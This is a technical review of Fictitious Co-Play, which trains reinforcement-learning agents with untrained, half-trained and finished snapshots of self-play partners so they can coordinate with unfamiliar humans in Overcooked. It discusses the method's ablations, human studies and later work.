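# Snapshots of partially trained agents as stand-ins for human partners

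## Background: training an agent to cooperate with strangers

A snapshot, usually called a "checkpoint" in research papers, is a frozen copy of a learning agent saved during its training. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, researchers use snapshots as practice partners for other agents. An agent that must eventually work with people it has never met can practise with a partner pool of snapshots, some saved when the partner could barely play and some when it had finished learning. Researchers can build this pool without recording human play. The agent trained with the pool is called the cooperator.

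### Shared rewards and self-play

The games in question have a shared reward: whatever one player earns, the other earns too, so neither gains from the other's mistakes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define the two-player version by its states, the actions open to the players, the chance of each next state once both have acted, a reward $R$ that depends on the state and the two actions, a distribution of starting states, and a fixed length $H$. A policy is an agent's complete rule of behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. When a cooperator with policy $\pi_c$ plays with a partner whose policy is $\pi_p$, the pair's expected return is the total reward of a game, averaged over chance:

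$$S(\pi_c,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}R(s_t,a^c_t,a^p_t)\right]$$

In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself, so it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises $S(\pi,\pi)$, and its partner changes whenever it does. A best response to a fixed set of partners $\mathcal{P}$ is the policy $\pi_c$ that earns the most with them on average, so it maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim\mathcal{P}}[S(\pi_c,\pi_p)]$.

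A game with two buttons shows what goes wrong with self-play. Two players each press left or right once, simultaneously. If they match, both score 1; if not, both score 0. A pair that trains together soon settles on one button and scores 1 every time. The game has two optimal policies, and which one the pair learns depends on accidents of the run, such as the random numbers that initialised the networks. If we pair agents from two separate runs, each equally likely to have ended on left or right, both press left with probability 1/4 and both press right with probability 1/4. They therefore match half the time and average 0.5, the same as if they pressed at random, even though each learned an optimal policy.

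The habit a pair settles on is a convention, which is an arbitrary but consistent way of doing a task when other ways would work as well, such as always passing on the left. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who described a convention as a regularity that sustains itself. For example, once my partner always presses left, I do worse if I press anything else.

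Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a larger version of the button game, in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score 1 if they pick the same one. Self-play agents score 1 with their training partner and about 0.1 with a stranger. If matching on one of the levers scores only 0.9, two sensible strangers should both pull that lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play never learns to do this, because matching on any other lever scores 1.

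Hu and colleagues also used the standard test for this failure, cross-play, in which agents trained separately play together. Their main example was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Twelve self-play agents from one training method averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. Cross-play is easy to run, and a method that fails it is unlikely to do well with people, but a method that passes may still do poorly with them. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues chose for their human test averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same design, but 9.15 with twenty members of a board game club.

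A partner pool cannot solve the button game if the players press only once. When half the partners in the pool press left and half press right, every policy earns 0.5 on average. Hu and colleagues, who had tried population training in Hanabi without success, noted that the approach had to fail in the lever game too. But if the same two players press ten times in a row, the best response to this pool is to press either button in the first round and copy the partner's choice from then on, which earns an average of 0.95 a round. So a pool of partners with different conventions is useful when a game lasts long enough to reveal the partner's habits and the cooperator can act on them. Cooking soup with a partner meets at least the first condition.

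### Overcooked

Most of the evidence on partner pools comes from one game, Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use it. The original is a commercial video game about running a chaotic kitchen, and Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the simplified research version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid. At each time step, a cook moves one square, stands still, or interacts with what is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks fetch three onions from a dispenser, one at a time, and put them in a pot. The soup cooks for 20 steps. Then a cook brings a dish, fills it at the pot and carries it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work. The cooks aim to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out.

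Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, which remain the standard test. Some mainly make it hard to move without colliding, while others make it hard to divide the work. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents separately in each kitchen, then compared the agents' scores when paired with copies of themselves with their scores when paired with one another.

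| Kitchen | Coordination problem | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | One tight room, where the cooks easily block each other | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms: one cook is near the serving counter, the other near the onions, so each should do the jobs that suit its side | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop: both cooks must go clockwise or both anticlockwise | 214 | 96 |
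| Forced Coordination | Two rooms: one cook has the onions and dishes, the other the pots and the serving counter, so neither can make a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop: a cook can work alone by walking round it, but passing onions across the middle counter is faster | 163 | 59 |

In the first two kitchens, agents do as well with strangers as with their training partners, so a method for zero-shot coordination has almost nothing to improve there, at least when both players are agents. In the other three, they do worse with strangers. Coordination Ring resembles the button game with walls added, so clashing conventions seem a natural explanation for the whole gap.

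Gessler and colleagues tested that reading and mostly rejected it. They kept training in pure self-play but started each game from a situation that had come up when separately trained agents played together. No agent practised with a different partner, so the agents had no chance to agree on conventions. Average cross-play scores still rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. Much of the trouble therefore came from unfamiliar situations. When a stranger leaves a plate on an odd counter or arrives two steps late, the agent faces a situation it never saw in training and has no useful response. The test somewhat overstates the benefit of the remedy, because the extra starting situations came from games among the same agents that later played each other. Even so, it leaves two ways a partner pool might help in Overcooked.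 The pool might teach the cooperator to handle several conventions, or it might just expose the cooperator to more situations.

### Learning from recorded people

Carroll and colleagues built their kitchens to explain why agents trained by self-play and related methods could beat unfamiliar human experts at Go and StarCraft, despite having learned largely by playing other agents. Their answer was that those games are competitive. They illustrated this with a small decision tree. In the competitive version, the agent plans for the worst and takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points. If the human opponent then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the shared-reward version, the agent assumes its partner will also play perfectly and takes the branch that leads to 8 points. If the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

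Carroll and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train an agent that takes human play into account. In this form of supervised learning, a network is given a description of a recorded situation and learns to predict what the person did next. They recorded pairs of people recruited online and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long, after discarding pairs that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. They split the games in two and trained a clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner. The other was the human proxy, a stand-in for people that was paired with the trained agents only in testing. The clones were crude and sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action.

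The main comparison was between agents trained by self-play, agents from a small population that trained together, and agents that learned by reinforcement to play well with the training clone. When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population agents scored far lower than they did with themselves and struggled to match even the plain clone. The clone-trained agents did much better. Carroll and colleagues then ran a study with 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent did best in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two, a weaker result than in simulation but in the same direction. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = .01). That analysis excludes 41 games across the three conditions, including many in which people mostly got in the agent's way to see what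 would happen. With those games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of significance (p = .06), but the advantage over the population agents remains significant.

The researchers' observations of play were consistent with the quantitative results. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for a soup there while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually moved in one direction for a given part of the task and bumped into people until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and, when carrying onions, tended to take whichever route the human had left free.

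Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the clone might have helped because it was erratic, rather than because it resembled a person. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to a wider range of situations, so perhaps any erratic partner would do. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population agents should also have been robust and still did poorly. I don't find that reply very convincing, since the population had only three members, all with the same network design. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) suspected that such a small group had lost its diversity, and in their own experiments a population of 32 did significantly better than self-play.

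Carroll and colleagues also said that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports a version of that experiment, in which self-play across many tasks improved coordination with new partners, even without a variety of partners in training. This result and the one from Gessler and colleagues make that possibility much more plausible than it looked in 2019.

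### Three kinds of variety

Human recordings are expensive, they raise privacy concerns, and each new task requires new ones. They are also scarce by the standards of reinforcement learning. Strouse and colleagues collected 60,000 steps of human play across the five kitchens for their own clones, while each of their learning agents trained for a billion steps. Researchers therefore developed methods intended to train agents without human data, though most kept the human proxy as a convenient test partner. The proxy is imperfect because it does not adapt as people do. Without recordings, the results depend heavily on which partners are in the training pool. Strouse and colleagues proposed Fictitious Co-Play, which fills the pool with self-play agents and their snapshots.

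Partners in a pool can differ in how well they play, which is called skill variety. Snapshots provide it without extra training, because the partners pass through the early stages anyway. Partners of similar skill can also differ in how they play, as when one circles clockwise and another anticlockwise. The simplest way to get this strategic variety is to train each partner separately from a different random start. Architectural variety is a difference in the design of the partners' neural networks. Strouse and colleagues varied whether a partner had memory and how wide its networks were. In the button game, an untrained agent that presses at random differs from a trained one in skill, a left-presser differs from a right-presser in strategy, and a large and a small network that both press left differ only in architecture.

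In real pools, snapshots can differ somewhat in strategy as well as in skill. A half-trained cook may be slow and may also favour a different pot from the expert it later becomes. Strategic variety is also hard to measure. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PopGen* that two cooks can walk quite different routes while following the same strategy, such as only ever carrying onions, and a measure based on their movements would count them as diverse.

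Some methods now coordinate with strangers without using a pool. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write cooking policies as computer programs. These programs beat every earlier method in cross-play on OvercookedV2, the harder successor that Gessler and colleagues built, but those cooking tests paired programs with other programs, not with people. Chirra and colleagues also consider it still unclear how to build a pool that covers the partners an agent is likely to meet. People vary in skill and strategy, and they learn and decide differently from any artificial partner. Which kind of variety in the pool prepares an agent to cooperate with them, and why?

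## How Fictitious Co-Play builds and uses its partner pool

Fictitious Co-Play uses a pool of partners that vary in both strategy and skill. Strouse and colleagues wanted a cooperator that would follow whichever convention a person prefers and be useful to both experts and people still learning the game. The method first produces the partners and then trains the cooperator with them. Its name comes from fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which agents train against past versions of themselves.

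### Stage one: making the partners

Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents separately, each by self-play. The agents had the same network design, learning algorithm and reward, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. Each run lasted a billion steps, and the training program saved a copy of the agent every 10 million steps, which gives 100 snapshots per run. The researchers then kept three snapshots of each agent:

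- the first, which they describe as a randomly initialised agent;
- the one whose reward came closest to half the reward of the last;
- the last, which is the fully trained agent.

This leaves 96 frozen partners, and the other 97 snapshots from each run play no further part.

The middle snapshot is taken when the agent reaches half its final reward, which usually isn't halfway through training. Suppose a partner delivers 10 soups a game after 150 million steps, 18 after 500 million, halfway through the run, and 20 at the end. A snapshot from the halfway point would be almost as good as the finished agent, so the pool would contain two experts and a beginner. Choosing by reward picks the snapshot at 150 million steps. It also makes the middling partners comparable across seeds, since agents learn faster in some runs than in others.

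The rule is still crude. An agent earns its reward in self-play, so half the final reward is half of what two fully trained copies earn together, which is weak evidence of how the snapshot would do with a better partner. Strouse and colleagues also trained each agent to play all five kitchens. If they averaged the reward over kitchens, a partner at the halfway mark might be mediocre everywhere, or excellent in two kitchens and helpless in the others. The pool also has nothing between an untrained agent and one that earns half the final reward.

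Each run produces the less skilled partners along with the finished agent, so they need no extra training in stage one. The 32 runs already take 32 billion steps, and training another 64 partners from new seeds would have tripled that. However, the larger pool leaves the cooperator less time with each partner in stage two. It trains for a billion steps, or about 10 million with each of the 96 partners, spread over five kitchens. With only the 32 finished agents, it would have had about 31 million steps with each.

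The different seeds are meant to supply different conventions, but nothing in the training pushes separate runs apart. Zhang and colleagues measured how much eight partners from a Fictitious Co-Play population differ. They collected situations from the partners' games and compared what each partner would do in them, using

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[H\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}H\big(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

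Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the eight partners' action probabilities in situation $s$, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many actions and zero when one action is certain. $D$ is zero if all eight partners would act alike in every situation. $D$ was lowest in Asymmetric Advantages (0.242) and Cramped Room (0.261), higher in Forced Coordination (0.281), and highest in Counter Circuit (0.377) and Coordination Ring (0.384).

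The kitchens rank in the same order by how many points Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents lost when paired with unfamiliar partners. So seeds seem to produce the most variety in the kitchens where it is most needed. But five kitchens is a small sample, and $D$ counts any difference in movement, even one unrelated to strategy.

### Stage two: training the cooperator

Before every practice game, the training program draws one of the 96 partners at random, each with the same probability. The two agents play, and only the cooperator learns from the result. If $\pi_{i,k}$ is the snapshot of partner $i$ with a fraction $k$ of its final reward (roughly, in the case of the middle one), the cooperator's policy $\pi_c$ should maximise

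$$J(\pi_c)=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\;\sum_{k\in\{0,\,1/2,\,1\}}S(\pi_c,\pi_{i,k})$$

where $S$ is the expected return of a pair, as before. This is the best response to the pool with every partner weighted equally. One more soup with an untrained partner raises $J$ exactly as much as one more soup with an expert. About a third of all practice games pair the cooperator with an agent that contributes next to nothing.

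The partners stay frozen so that the cooperator has to do all the adapting. If they kept learning, the untrained ones would soon improve, and the differences in skill would disappear. The partners would also adjust to the cooperator while it adjusted to them, and in the button game such a pair would settle on one button again. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, call the result a "secret handshake", a convention that a new human partner does not share. They add that learning becomes unstable when both sides learn at once, because each faces a partner whose behaviour keeps shifting. A frozen partner follows fixed rules, so the cooperator can treat it as part of the kitchen.

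Strouse and colleagues compared this with population play, in which 32 agents all learn together in random pairs. The researchers expected these agents to drift towards the same way of playing, because each gets more reward by matching the others.

The cooperator also needs some way to find out which partner it has been given. For any pool,

$$\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i,k}S(\pi,\pi_{i,k})\;\le\;\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i,k}\max_{\pi}S(\pi,\pi_{i,k})$$

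The left side is the score of the best single cooperator. The right side is the average score if each partner were paired with its own specialist. The gap is the score lost by not knowing the partner in advance, and memory can reduce it. In the ten-round button game, the specialists would score 1 per round, while a cooperator would average 0.95 with memory and 0.5 without it.

In Overcooked, the cooperator can see where its partner stands and what it is holding, so a single frame tells it more about its partner than in the button game. Some differences between partners still show only over time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes a test in which the partner has stopped playing and the cooperator should pick up the soup and deliver it alone. The cooperator can't recognize this from one frame, because a partner that has stopped playing looks the same as one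 that is about to move.

Strouse and colleagues gave their cooperator a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network component that carries information from one step to the next. The cooperator also receives its own previous action and reward as inputs. They said they chose this design because it worked best across all the kitchens, and they did not test whether the memory was tracking the partner.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a newer cooperator, trained with early, middle and late snapshots, could recognise its partner's skill. They fitted a simple classifier to guess the partner's stage of training from the cooperator's memory. In the model they show, the guesses were better than chance and improved as the game went on. The same classifier could not recover the partner's stage from the memory of an agent trained by self-play across many kitchens, without a pool. These results are good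 evidence that a cooperator can learn to recognise skill from this kind of pool. But Zhang and colleagues also trained their cooperator to predict the next state of the game, which rewards keeping track of the partner, so the original cooperator may have learned less.

### How many seeds are enough

Strouse and colleagues varied the number of seeds and tested each cooperator with their human proxy. The scores are the average number of deliveries the pair made per 540-step game, averaged across the five kitchens. The spread is the standard deviation over five training runs of the cooperator.

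| Seeds | Partners in the pool | Deliveries | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 24 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 48 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 96 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 192 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| 128 | 384 | 10.8 | 0.6 |

Going from 4 seeds to 16 adds 1.8 deliveries, far more than the spread between runs. Beyond 16, the gains are within the noise, while the training required for stage one doubles with every row. Strouse and colleagues put the plateau at around 32 seeds and used 32 everywhere else, though 16 and 32 are hard to tell apart on these figures.

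More seeds clearly help, up to a point, but the experiment does not separate the effect of varied strategies from that of varied skill. Each new seed adds both a finished agent, perhaps with a new convention, and a half-trained agent with its own mistakes. The number of seeds can't be the main factor, because even the pool with four seeds did better with the proxy than 32 seeds without their snapshots. Strouse and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with real people.

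### An earlier version in Space Invaders

Before Fictitious Co-Play, Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes (2021) had already trained agents with partially trained partners in *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments*. They used a version of Space Invaders in which two players maximise their joint score. They trained one network to control both players, then extracted single-player policies at four points in training, from novice to expert. They froze each of the three less skilled policies and trained a separate helper as the best response to it.

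The expert was a poor helper. The second-level agent scored 1,134 with a copy of itself, 963 with the expert and 2,434 with the helper trained for it. Human players showed the same pattern, and although there were only ten of them, the differences were large. They averaged 704 with the second-level agent, 545 with the expert and 1,547 with the helper trained for that agent.

Tylkin and colleagues also changed the reward to make two second-level partners with different styles, one that preferred to stay close to the other player and one that preferred to keep away. The results allow a rough comparison between mismatches in skill and in style. A helper trained for the wrong skill level scored 1 to 25 percent less than the helper trained for the right one. The helper trained for the ordinary second-level partner scored about 35 percent less with each of the two style-specific partners than the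 helper trained for that style.

If Overcooked worked the same way, practice at one level of skill would carry over fairly well to others, and varying the partners' style would improve a pool more than varying their skill. The comparison has two limits. The researchers imposed the styles through the reward, so the styles may be stronger than any that random seeds produce. The range of skill was also narrower than in Fictitious Co-Play, since even the novice scored 878 with a copy of itself, whereas an untrained cook in Overcooked delivers almost nothing. Strouse and colleagues present their method as an extension of this one, with several skill levels and many seeds in place of a single partner.

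### How later work sets up the pool

Researchers have since used the method widely, mostly as a baseline. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes it as using snapshots from the start, middle and end of training, but varies its own partners by giving each one random extra rewards. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) takes initial, middle and final snapshots for two pools. The first follows plain Fictitious Co-Play. For the second, the partners are trained with a bonus for variety, and the cooperator practises more often with the partners it does badly with.

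*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a small pool of early, middle and final snapshots in an Overcooked gridworld. Simmons and colleagues applied the method to Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, which they split so that one player fires the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They made their snapshot pool the same size as a rival pool of 45 simulated partners with human-like reaction delays and limits on perception, so that they could compare sources of variety rather than amounts of it.

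*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* and *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, both by Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (May 2026), use the same kind of partner pool as each other.

| Work | Self-play runs | Snapshots | Other variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strouse and colleagues | 32 | 3 per run, the middle one at half the final reward | Seeds |
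| Gessler and colleagues | 8 | 3 per run, including the final agent | Seeds |
| *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* | 10 | 3 per run: early, middle, final | Seeds |
| Ahmad and colleagues, both papers | 16 | Taken from intermediate stages | A training term that pushes the partners' styles apart |
| Simmons and colleagues | 15 | 3 per run, one for each tier of skill | Separate training runs |
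| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 3 per run: early, middle, late | Seeds and computer-generated kitchens |

Using three snapshots per training run has become common, but the "middle" snapshot can be defined in different ways. If it is taken halfway through training time, the pool may contain more near-experts than the original Fictitious Co-Play pool did.

The two May 2026 papers are useful because they hold the pool fixed and change the cooperator. In both, a high-level policy picks one of a few short routines (called "skills" in the papers, though the term doesn't refer to playing ability), and a low-level policy carries it out. The first paper rewards the cooperator when a routine looks consistent across similar partners and distinct from other routines. The second rewards it when different routines lead to different actions. Ahmad and colleagues tested all the cooperators with early, intermediate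 and final versions of new partners. A varied pool was not enough if the cooperator could not use it. In Asymmetric Advantages, the plain Fictitious Co-Play cooperator scored 90.6 and the one from the first paper scored 145.8, while an older method for learning routines scored 1.5 after training with the same partners.

The pool was less varied in some kitchens than the method used to build it would suggest. When Ahmad and colleagues paired its members with one another, they found distinct groups of compatible partners in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but more uniform behaviour in the other three kitchens. One of those was Coordination Ring, where one would expect some partners to move clockwise and others anticlockwise.

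Both papers also report tests with people, comparing their methods with another that uses routines. After rounding, the average human scores in the two papers are identical in all five kitchens, though the papers describe different methods and different numbers of participants (19 and 24). Neither set of human results should carry much weight until someone explains this match.

Pool size matters when interpreting later comparisons, because several later versions use about 8 seeds or fewer. With 8 seeds, the original method delivered 9.1 soups with the human proxy, against 10.6 with 32. In other setups, adding seeds may well stop helping sooner, for example when a cooperator learns only one kitchen at a time. Training can also be much shorter, as in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, where the cooperator gets two million steps for 30 partners, or about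 67,000 steps each. However, its simpler gridworld may need far less practice than learning from images.

That paper attributes the method's weak results to the pool. Its self-play runs tended to converge on similar policies, and the cooperator learned to leave the work to its partner. Two such cooperators scored poorly when paired. This is a real weakness of relying on random seeds to produce different conventions, but a poor score from ten seeds and a short run is weaker evidence against the full method.

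## What happens when the snapshots are removed

The partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool differ in both random seed and stage of training, with 32 seeds and three stages for each. To measure how much the stages contribute, Strouse and colleagues ran an ablation in which they trained another cooperator with only the 32 finished partners. They then compared it to the full version, pairing each first with artificial partners and then with people.

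### Snapshots and varied network designs

The researchers also tested whether architectural variety could add to the benefit of snapshots or replace them. They trained another 32 self-play partners, eight in each of four designs, which varied in whether the partner had memory and whether its policy and value networks were 16 or 256 units wide. One new cooperator practised with three snapshots of each partner, and another practised only with the finished versions. All the cooperators had the same design and learning algorithm, so they differed only in their practice partners.

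The scores below are average deliveries in a 540-step game across the five kitchens, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Test partner | Seeds and snapshots | Seeds only | Seeds, designs and snapshots | Seeds and designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human proxy | 10.6 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 0.4 | 9.9 ± 0.6 | 7.0 ± 0.8 |
| 60 varied self-play agents | 11.2 ± 0.1 | 6.9 ± 0.1 | 11.1 ± 0.4 | 8.6 ± 0.4 |
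| Untrained agents | 8.6 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.5 |

With the human proxy, the cooperator makes 5.9 fewer deliveries when the snapshots are removed, a loss of more than half. Varying the partners' designs recovers 2.3 of those deliveries, but it doesn't help when the pool already has snapshots. In that case deliveries fall from 10.6 to 9.9, a drop that is close to the spread between runs and may be chance. The other differences in the human proxy row are well outside that spread, though the spread may not include variation from which partners were drawn.

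Architectural variety helps only when the pool has no snapshots, so the two probably provide some of the same benefit. A network 16 units wide without memory probably cooks worse after training than one 256 units wide with memory. If so, varying the architecture also varies skill, and architecture itself accounts for less than the full 2.3 deliveries. Two widths, with or without memory, also cover few of the ways agents can differ. Every partner learned from the same reward with the same algorithm, so the result is weak evidence about partners that plan ahead or learn in some other way.

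The full cooperator also did better with the human proxy than a cooperator trained with a behavioural clone did. This comparison is demanding because the clone and the proxy were made from different halves of the same set of recordings.

### Test partners that resemble the pool

The other two rows of the table are easier tests for a cooperator trained with snapshots. Strouse and colleagues produced the 60 varied self-play agents by training five new seeds in each of the four designs and including each one untrained, half-trained and finished. Two thirds of these test partners were therefore untrained or half-trained, and only the snapshot pools contained agents like that.

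The untrained agents in the bottom row are five of those 60, which makes a rough breakdown possible. Suppose all 20 untrained agents in the group were about as hard to work with as these five. Then the full cooperator's average with the 40 half-trained and finished agents was

$$\frac{3\times 11.2-8.6}{2}=12.5$$

and the same sum gives about 9.9 for the cooperator trained with seeds only. The advantage from snapshots is 7.6 deliveries with untrained partners and about 2.6 with the rest, so well over half of the gap in the middle row comes from partners that can't cook at all. For the cooperator trained with varied designs and no snapshots, the figure is 11.3, only 1.2 behind the full version. With partners that have learned something, then, the choice of pool matters much less than the table suggests.

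This test also favoured architectural variety, since three quarters of the test partners had a design that the plain pool lacked. Yet the cooperator trained with the plain pool and its snapshots did as well as the one trained with all four designs (11.2 and 11.1). Apparently, the unfamiliarity of a partner's network was not in itself a problem for it.

An untrained partner does little except wander about and press buttons at random, so the cooperator has to do nearly all the work, and in Forced Coordination it cannot finish a soup alone. The full cooperator still averaged 8.6 deliveries, while the one trained with seeds only averaged 1.0. Strouse and colleagues found the self-play, population and clone-trained agents brittle in this test too. Few human partners would be this unhelpful, so the result is mainly useful as a sign of how much these agents depended on a competent partner.

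### The study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 US residents through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. After a tutorial and a practice game alone, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with partners and kitchens in random order. The partners were:

- the full cooperator;
- the cooperator trained without snapshots;
- a self-play agent;
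- an agent from a population of 32 that had all learned together;
- an agent trained with a behavioural clone.

Every participant played with all five kinds of agent, so differences between the agents' results could not come from comparing different groups of people. After every second game, participants stated which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly, on a five-point scale. They earned \$4.00 plus 10 cents for each soup. The average bonus was \$6.74, or about 67 soups, which is 3.4 a game.

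Teams with the full cooperator delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, and participants significantly preferred it to each of the others. In the table, $t$ is the average difference divided by its standard error, with the degrees of freedom in brackets.

| Full cooperator compared with | Soups delivered | Stated preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator without snapshots | t(797) = 14.4, p < 0.001 | t(384.7) = 3.0, p = 0.003 |
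| Self-play | t(1707) = 12.3, p < 0.001 | t(329.6) = 4.9, p < 0.001 |
| Population play | t(1707) = 8.2, p < 0.001 | t(399.0) = 2.5, p = 0.011 |
| Clone-trained agent | t(1707) = 7.8, p < 0.001 | t(343.1) = 2.0, p = 0.047 |

These figures can be turned into approximate effect sizes. The degrees of freedom fit 456 games with each kind of agent, so the gap in standard deviations is about

$$t\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{456}}\approx 0.066\,t$$

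where the standard deviation is the variation between games that remains after allowing for differences between participants. Removing the snapshots cost about 0.95 standard deviations. The full cooperator was ahead of self-play by about 0.8, and ahead of population play and the clone-trained agent by about 0.5 each.

On these estimates, the cooperator trained with 32 finished partners did worse with people than the agent from population play, and perhaps no better than plain self-play. The comparison is indirect, because the ablation was analyzed separately and the variation between games may have differed. But that variation would have to be about 75 percent larger in the main analysis for the cooperator trained without snapshots to match population play. So the different random seeds, which were meant to supply the variety of conventions, seem to have helped little without the snapshots.

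The preferences agree with the scores but are much weaker. The preference over the clone-trained agent is barely significant, despite a clear difference in soups delivered. Participants also responded to something besides output, since they preferred the clone-trained agent to the population agent (p = 0.003) even though teams with the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. Because participants were paid per soup, their preferences may still partly reflect earnings.

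In every kitchen, the full cooperator delivered at least as many soups as the self-play, population and clone-trained agents. Participants preferred it less consistently, sometimes favouring another agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. The cooks in those two kitchens work in separate rooms and cannot get in each other's way, so a considerate partner has less chance to stand out.

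Participants' written comments were mostly about how well their partners adapted. One participant complained that some partners "were chaotic and I could not find a way to adapt to them." Another, who moved more slowly than the agents, wanted partners that would take the tomatoes and plates they were handed. It is unclear from either comment which agent the person meant.

This is strong evidence that snapshots helped people score more in these kitchens, but each game lasted only 300 steps, so a pair had one minute to work out a division of labour before the partner changed. The study also did not test whether varied architectures help when the partner is a person. Strouse and colleagues used the tests with artificial partners to decide which agents were worth the expense of human testing, and they included neither of the cooperators trained with varied architectures.

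### Other explanations for the gap

Removing the snapshots also cut the pool from 96 partners to 32. The smaller pool is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, since a pool of only 12, made from four seeds and their snapshots, was enough for 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy. Too little practice with each partner can't explain the gap either, since a smaller pool leaves more time for each one. Strouse and colleagues did not train a pool of 96 fully trained partners from 96 seeds, which would have been the direct control.

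Snapshots may help mainly by creating unfamiliar situations, a possibility that is harder to rule out. An untrained cook may stand in a doorway for half the game or leave an onion where no competent player would put it. The cooperator then has to learn what to do next, even if it learns nothing about skill. Gessler and colleagues raised cross-play scores by adding such situations without adding partners, and concluded that the original Overcooked is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. If they are right, the ablation may mostly measure how many situations each pool covers.

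McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found something similar by varying the kitchen. They trained agents in self-play on between 1 and 10,000 computer-generated kitchens, then paired agents from different training runs in a kitchen they had all practised in. The best pairs had trained on 100 or 1,000 kitchens. Scores generally fell when only one of the two had trained on a single kitchen, although two such agents scored fairly well together. None of these agents had practised with a variety of partners, so the benefit of training on more kitchens must have come from something else.

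An experiment could separate the two explanations by training a cooperator only with finished partners but starting its games from situations that arose in games with snapshots. If this recovered most of the 5.9 deliveries, the partners' skill would matter mainly because of the situations it produces. There might then be better ways to produce those situations than saving half-trained agents, though the distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants a cooperator that works.

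### Untrained or half-trained partners

Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained snapshots together, so the ablation does not show which of them the cooperator needs. The distinction matters in practice because anyone can add an untrained partner to the pool by initialising a network at random, without saving snapshots during training. If untrained partners produce the whole benefit, snapshots from intermediate stages of training are unnecessary, and adding some partners that act at random would be enough.

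The breakdown of results by type of test partner gives a small hint that practice with snapshots teaches more than how to work alone. The advantage of about 2.6 deliveries came in games with half-trained and finished agents, in equal numbers, and even the half-trained ones could cook to some extent. The cooperator might still have learned the relevant behaviour entirely from untrained partners, for example by getting used to doing a job itself when nobody else did it.

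Later studies vary skill in other ways but do not settle the matter. In their Lunar Lander version of Fictitious Co-Play, Simmons and colleagues put all three tiers of skill in one pool and compared it with other sources of variety, so their results do not show the effect of each tier separately. They tested every cooperator with 50 new partners. Cooperators trained with partners that had human-like delays and limits on perception matched the strongest of the other methods and were the only ones whose performance did not depend on how their training partners had been made. The paper describes a study with human players that had not yet been run.

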